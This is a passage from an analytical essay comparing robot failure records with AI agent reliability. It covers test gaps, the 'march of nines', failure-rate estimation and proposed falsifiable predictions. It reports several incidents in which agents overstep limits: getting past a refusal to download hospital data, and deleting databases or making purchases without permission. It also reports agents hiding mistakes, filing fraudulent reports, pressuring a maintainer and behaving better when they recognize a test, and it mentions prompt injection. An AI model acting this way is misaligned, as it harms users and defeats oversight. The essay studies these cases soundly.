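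Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing a test, and AISI's replay can't show how much of it would carry over to a real project.

### The causes that robots share

Many of these failures fit the categories that engineers use for robots. Faulty tools and connections seem to matter less than one might expect. Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or return errors 20% of the time, and most models coped well by retrying or using an alternative. They acknowledge that they tested only some of the disruptions an agent meets in practice. In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the problem was an internet connection that worked when it should have been restricted or absent.

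Agents cause more damage when they misread context. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports from several developers in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission. It attributes the losses to misinterpreted instructions and permissions. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy and deletes it makes a similar error to a driverless car that identifies cones correctly but drives between them. METR also noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves. Claudius had both problems when it priced tungsten cubes without looking up their cost.

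People's instructions contributed to nearly every case. AISI's testers set unsolvable tasks, and Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into bad deals for fun, much as children at a Japanese mall tormented a robot to see how it would react. Rabanser and colleagues found that even rewording that kept an instruction's meaning, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", made many models do noticeably worse. The same models handled broken tools well, so a customer service agent may be more at risk from its customers' phrasing than from a server fault.

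Failed recovery is the hardest category to apply. Claudius's discounts fit easily, because the agent learned of the error and then repeated it. But the model that downloaded the hospital data met a refusal, tried something else and got past it. Robot engineers would normally call getting past an obstacle a successful recovery, but this agent should have stopped when it was refused.

### What does not fit

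In the hospital case, the tools worked, no one had told the model to break in, and its reasoning included an objection to what it was doing. Carlson and Murphy's categories for robot failures cover physical breakdowns and human errors, but not a system that works as built and pursues its assigned goal by means nobody approved. Honig and Oron-Gilad include deliberate violations, but only those committed by people against robots.

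It is fair to call this a design failure, since developers chose the training and the graders, but the label is too broad to be useful. It would also cover a badly placed switch, which an engineer could fix by moving it. Developers have no comparably reliable way to make an agent persist with a software bug but give up at a locked door, and Forlini notes that no sure solution is known.

Agents also misreport what they did. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one group of OpenAI's cases as models that hid mistakes and broke rules. Some false reports are honest errors in which the agent misunderstood the situation, as when a model controlling a robot put cubes on a box's transparent lid and reported that they were inside. Honest error can't explain fake accounts set up to pressure a maintainer, and it doesn't seem to explain fraudulent evaluation reports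 either.

A false report does more damage than a single failure. People who study robots generally rely on sensors, safety drivers or a crew's dive notes, and a broken robot can't mislead the crew with a false account. If an agent writes the summary of its own work, its failures may never enter the record. The grader in the October case was itself meant to check other models.

### How many runs went well?

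OpenAI's list doesn't include the number of runs its agents made, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases. One of the few available rates comes from a separate system that monitors OpenAI's internal coding agents. According to AINews, the system reviewed tens of millions of runs, and each of the most common kinds of misbehavior, including deception and getting around restrictions, appeared in less than 1% of traffic.

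That upper bound is loose, because one percent of ten million runs is 100,000, and most of those could be trivial or a few could be serious. The monitor flagged problems within 30 minutes, but OpenAI took months to find many of the cases from training and evaluation. The company extended monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic only after the incidents, so the number of cases it found depended partly on where it had been looking.

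The delay also distorts the trend. Most of the 19 cases date from May and June, which could be because OpenAI's later safeguards worked or because later cases hadn't been found yet. If a case takes two or three months to be found, a list from mid-October will include almost none from August and September, even if nothing improved. A fairer comparison would count only the cases from each month that were found within a set period, such as 90 days.

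Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance mainly shows that Anthropic had published more incidents in enough detail to include. Similarly, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in the AISI test, but ranking the two models would require knowing how many runs each had and how long those runs were.

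OpenAI acknowledges that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misbehavior in training, evaluation and deployment, according to SiliconANGLE. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries to set out the choices involved in creating one, including who must report, whether near misses count and what happens after a report.

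Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without a measure of how much work the agents did. The number of runs is a poor measure, because an agent may rename a file in one run and work on a program for two days in another. A better unit, based on METR's method, is the hours a person would have needed for the same work. If companies published those hours, each agent's tools and permissions, and the number of times a person had to step in, an outsider could calculate something close to a robot's mean time between failures.

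## Whether robot records predict the failures of software agents

Robots and software agents have failed in some of the same ways, but that alone is weak support for a forecast. The forecast needs an argument whose steps can be checked separately:

1. Many robots failed in the field because they met conditions their developers had not tested, and not only because parts wore out.
2. Software agents with open-ended tasks meet conditions that are just as varied.
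3. Tests of software agents have much the same gaps as tests of robots.
4. Software agents will therefore fail more often in deployment than their test results suggest, and they will become reliable first where the operating domain is narrow and a person is nearby to help.

The conclusion is mainly about the gap between tests and deployment, and it doesn't settle how good agents will become. An agent that succeeds in 99.9% of tests and 99% of real jobs would fail ten times as often in deployment as in tests, but it could still be very useful.

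### Did unfamiliar conditions cause the robots' failures?

The early records are a problem for this argument. Broken effectors, worn vehicles and faulty control systems dominate the failures that Carlson and Murphy collected. A software agent has no physical parts to break, so if bad hardware made robots unreliable, their failure records are a poor guide to how agents will fail.

However, many early robots had little opportunity to fail in other ways. Operators drove the World Trade Center robots by remote control, so the robots had no scene-interpretation software that could fail. When robots began to make their own decisions, other causes of failure appeared. Hardware accounted for only about 11% of the disengagements in Google's first report on its driverless cars. Agia names open-ended variability, distribution shift and compounding errors as the main threats to learned policies after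 deployment, and all of these can also affect software agents.

A commentary in Communications of the ACM mentions a driverless car that got stuck in concrete and concludes that there is always something new, however much data a company trains on. Such stories show that many kinds of odd events happen, but not how much those events contribute to the failure rate, because the news covers a car stuck in concrete and not one with a dead battery.

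The premise is also worded too loosely, because almost any failure can be blamed on untested conditions, including a cable that breaks after 1,000 hours when nobody had tested it for that long. A stricter rule would count a failure only if the same system succeeds when the condition returns to normal. By that rule, scene changes caused about half the failures of the best policy in the LIBERO-MAX simulation, but the field records rarely allow such a comparison. The field records support the claim that many failures came from unfamiliar conditions, which is enough for the argument, but they don't show that most did.

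### Is a computer as varied as a street?

Software agents will probably cause fewer problems than robots, mainly because a company can log everything an agent does, test it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the computer system) and restore any files it damages. A street can't be restored this way after a robot makes a mistake.

Software agents' failures will probably have milder consequences than robots' failures, but the agents can still face a wide variety of situations. An agent that answers a company's email may get a message from anyone about anything, and its own users add to the variety. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues for teams of people and agents before full autonomy, notes that people's instructions often leave out details and that an agent without the relevant common sense may fill them in wrongly.

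Also, only some of an agent's mistakes can be undone. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts earlier chatbots, whose errors were mostly misinformation, bias or inappropriate language, with agents, whose output changes the state of other systems. Rabanser and colleagues give two examples from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation. A company can restore a database if it has a backup, although it may lose any orders placed since the backup was made. The purchase may be refundable. But if an agent emails one employee's salary to another, the company can't undo the disclosure.

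Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per job, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and 5% of harmful actions can't be undone. At 1,000 jobs a day, it will take about 200 harmful actions a day, ten of them permanent. Being able to undo the other 190 is a big advantage over a robot, provided that somebody notices them in time, but ten permanent ones a day may still be too many.

Owners can also restrict an agent more strictly than a robot, for example by denying it permission to delete anything. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) applies the concept of an operating domain, taken from driverless cars, to AI agents that control equipment at large research facilities. An agent at the paper's Level 3 acts alone only within stated limits, such as certain sample types and energy ranges, and otherwise hands control back to a person. The paper also calls for tests that penalize an agent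 for failing to switch to a safe fallback when its predictions no longer match the experiment.

This works well for beam energy because a simple program can check whether a number is out of range. It's harder to write a check for an unusual email. An owner could forbid the agent to send any email without approval, but then somebody has to read them all. The owner loses more of this advantage as the job becomes more open-ended.

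So the premise is plausible for open-ended jobs and wrong for many others. A company could test it by applying the Good–Turing estimate to its agent's logs of unusual situations.

### Do the agents' tests have the same gaps?

Like robot tests, many agent benchmarks reset the system before every task and leave out long jobs and hostile people. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an older forum essay, argues that benchmarks score a model on its average performance, but a good average isn't enough for a driverless car. The essay gives this as the main reason driverless cars seemed stuck while language models advanced rapidly.

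Rabanser and colleagues make a similar criticism of accuracy scores, which treat a formatting error the same as a deleted file. They measure safety but keep it out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and disastrously in the other 1%.

Even a separate safety score can't rule out rare disasters if the test is small. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. Running GAIA's 165 tasks five times each gives only 825 runs per model. With no dangerous failures in those runs, the upper limit on the probability would be about 0.36%, roughly 360 times what the standard allows. The true limit is even higher, because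 five runs of the same task are not independent.

Unlike robot developers, agent developers can copy an entire workplace, run an agent in it thousands of times overnight and replay last month's real customer requests. This could shrink the gap considerably. But a recorded customer can't react to what the agent does. If the agent offers a refund that the human clerk refused, the recording doesn't show how the customer would have responded. Developers can have another AI model play the customer, but the test is then only as good as the model's imitation of real customers. Learned simulators for robots have the same problem.

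### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, is the best-known proponent of comparing agents with driverless cars. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalls a ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. The drive was perfect, but the product that seemed close took many more years.

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on:

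number of nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

Karpathy says each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration needs only the first nine, so a team with an impressive demonstration may have done a quarter of the work for a product that needs four. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, though he was unsure of the count. The rule is one engineer's impression of one project.

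Karpathy applies the rule where failure can do serious harm. He exempts casual programming but includes a company's production code, where a mistake might expose millions of people's Social Security numbers.

One of Patel's objections was that much of the time spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down another road. General models already have a good deal of both, so deploying them in a new field might be like taking a finished driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the models provide so much without further work, because they still had many gaps.

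Later evidence favors Patel on ability. In the LEAF tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra often recovered from hidden traps that nobody had written rules for. But an agent that copes better with novelty will do better both in tests and at work. The gap between its test and work performance closes only if the test contains as much novelty as the job, or if the agent copes so well that novelty hardly matters.

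Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed, calling bits "a million times easier" than anything physical. That is a good reason to expect agents to spread faster than robotaxis, but not to expect fewer failures per job. If agents spread before they become highly reliable, there will be more failures in total.

### Brooks on the road to deployment

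The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, expects deployment to take even longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, even though copying it costs nothing. Linux, for example, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Self-driving cars are taking longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway in 1987, and Waymo still has only a few thousand vehicles.

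Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives the example of a contribution Brooks made to another field 40 years earlier, which took 30 years to start becoming practical. Brooks still calls this a golden age for deploying robots in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025), thanks to cheap parts from phones and electric scooters.

Some products spread slowly because they don't work well enough, and others because businesses don't want to change how they operate, which is a reason Brooks gives for the slow adoption of software. Linux took 21 years to spread, but it became reliable sooner than that. These adoption histories are therefore weaker evidence about failure rates than the robot records are.

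In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars: customer agents, remote staff who can give the cars commands, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Mobile robots from Robust AI, Brooks's current company, work in warehouses and factories without remote operators, and any worker there can grab a robot by its handlebar and redirect it. This fits the prediction that reliability comes first in a narrow domain with help nearby, although Brooks has an interest in the company and gives no failure rate.

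In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money. Brooks also expects progress in language models to come from mechanisms that restrict what they can do, and argues that more training doesn't necessarily improve them. The claim about training looks weaker now that newer models do much better on the Remote Labor Index.

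### Can rapid progress overtake the comparison?

In October 2025 Karpathy expected a "decade of agents", but in February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* called the change a dramatic reversal. The reversal shows that an expert with the driverless-car comparison firmly in mind can badly underestimate how fast agents improve. But it doesn't refute the march of nines, because long before an agent is safe to leave alone, it can be very useful to a programmer who checks its work.

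Coding also doesn't clearly fit the claim that agents become useful first in narrow domains. Brooks calls it a narrow field in which coding assistants have made real progress. Karpathy considers software engineering much broader than driving, which is only one of thousands of things people do. If Karpathy is right, agents became useful early in a broad field, perhaps because programmers can easily check code by running it. It is hard to tell from robot records whether tasks are automated early because they are narrow or because they are easy to check. Of the five industrial tasks that Epoch AI graded, only picking and placing warehouse items had reached full production, and that task is both narrow and easy to check.

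The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress than Karpathy or Brooks did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI systems that a company would prefer to the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of AI having so large an effect was below 4%.

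The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. That was still fast, because the scenario had predicted very rapid progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply to the interview, also says progress is unlikely to stall soon.

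We can roughly compare this pace with Tesla's by converting it into nines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time for the length of task that agents can complete at about 4 to 4.5 months. On the Weibull curve that Ord fitted to METR's data, the failure rate on tasks much shorter than an agent's 50% horizon is approximately

failure rate ≈ 0.69 × (t / H)^k

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k is the Weibull parameter. For the failure rate to fall tenfold, H has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k):

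| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the horizon needed for one more nine | 10-fold | 46-fold |
| Time this takes at the current doubling rate | 13 to 15 months | 22 to 25 months |

By Karpathy's count, Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. With a constant failure rate, agents would gain nines about twice as fast. With the value of k that Ord found for most agents, they would gain nines at about Tesla's pace, even though the length of tasks they can complete doubles three times a year. The comparison is rough, because Karpathy was guessing and there is little data at high success rates. If progress accelerates as Lifland and colleagues expect, the time between nines will shorten.

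Their forecast is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who expects the nines to take a decade, but less of one to the claim that tests make agents look too reliable. A company that wanted to replace its researchers with AI would have to use tests and trials to decide whether the AI was good enough, so a misleading test would matter even more.

### Where robot records may understate the risk

A robot with a dead motor usually stops, which limits the damage and lets people see that something is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood its task can keep working for hours, with each step building on the error.

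Agents also get through work quickly. Patel and Karpathy discussed a hypothetical coding agent that makes catastrophic mistakes as rarely as human drivers have accidents. The agent would reach its next mistake much sooner because it writes code constantly. If a careful employee makes one serious mistake in seven years of full-time work, or about 14,000 hours, a thousand equally careful agents working around the clock at a human pace would make one about every 14 hours.

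Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes, so having one check another's work catches fewer errors than an independent check would. If a clerk approves 1% of forged invoices, an equally careful second clerk who checks independently cuts that to 0.01%. If both clerks are copies of one model and the same forgeries fool them, the rate stays close to 1%. Shared infrastructure can also make many agents fail together. The commentary in Communications of the ACM also describes ten driverless cars that stalled in a busy street after they lost contact with their control center.

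The people who interfered with robots were mostly curious, annoyed or playing. Karpathy asks what people will do to software agents that is equivalent to putting a traffic cone on a Waymo car. One candidate is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. Unlike the children who kicked a robot in a mall, a thief who finds a successful attack has a reason to repeat it against every agent that runs on the same model. The encounter rate therefore rises once an attack works, whereas the formula for rare events assumes a fixed rate. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their study, so an agent that scores well on their measures may still be vulnerable to them.

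Finally, an agent may pursue aims that its developers didn't intend. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI systems that do research, and warn that companies are not on track to make these systems pursue the goals people want. The incidents published so far don't prove that any agent has lasting goals of its own. A habit, learned in training, of finishing tasks by any available means could explain many of these incidents.

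Either would undermine the rule of three, which holds only if the chance of failure is the same in testing and deployment. A cracked seal leaks whether or not an inspector is watching. But an agent that recognizes a test and behaves better in it could pass a million test runs and still fail often in deployment. Evaluators already face this problem, as the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident showed.

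### Predictions that could prove false

If tests overstate agents' reliability, agents will complete a smaller share of customers' jobs than of benchmark tasks that take a person equally long. A company could check this by having outside reviewers use the benchmark's rules to grade all of the first 500 jobs that customers assign. With 500 jobs, the result would be accurate to within about four percentage points. If most agents did as well on customers' jobs as on the benchmark tasks, the argument's central claim would be wrong.

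The argument also implies that agents with a short list of permitted actions and a person on call will be the first to complete 99% of their jobs without serious errors. Testing this would require companies to publish success and intervention rates by type of job for agents based on the same model. The data should cover broad work that is easy to check, such as programming, and narrow work that is hard to check, such as judging insurance claims. If the programming agents reached 99% first, ease of checking would matter more than a narrow domain.

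If the march of nines applies to agents, raising success from 90% to 99% on a fixed set of long tasks will take more than a year. METR or a similar organization could test this by running successive models on unpublished tasks. About 1,000 independent tasks would be enough to measure a 99% success rate to within 0.6 percentage points. If one developer's models went from 90% to 99% within six months, that would be strong evidence for the view of Lifland and colleagues.

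Shared faults should make failures cluster in time, even among unrelated customers. If failures were independent and the workload steady, the daily number of failures across all customers would have a variance about equal to its mean. With shared faults, the variance should be at least twice the mean, and failures should peak after model updates and newly discovered attacks. A model provider could check this using its customers' logs, but it would have to count server outages separately because they would produce clusters even if the model's own errors were independent.
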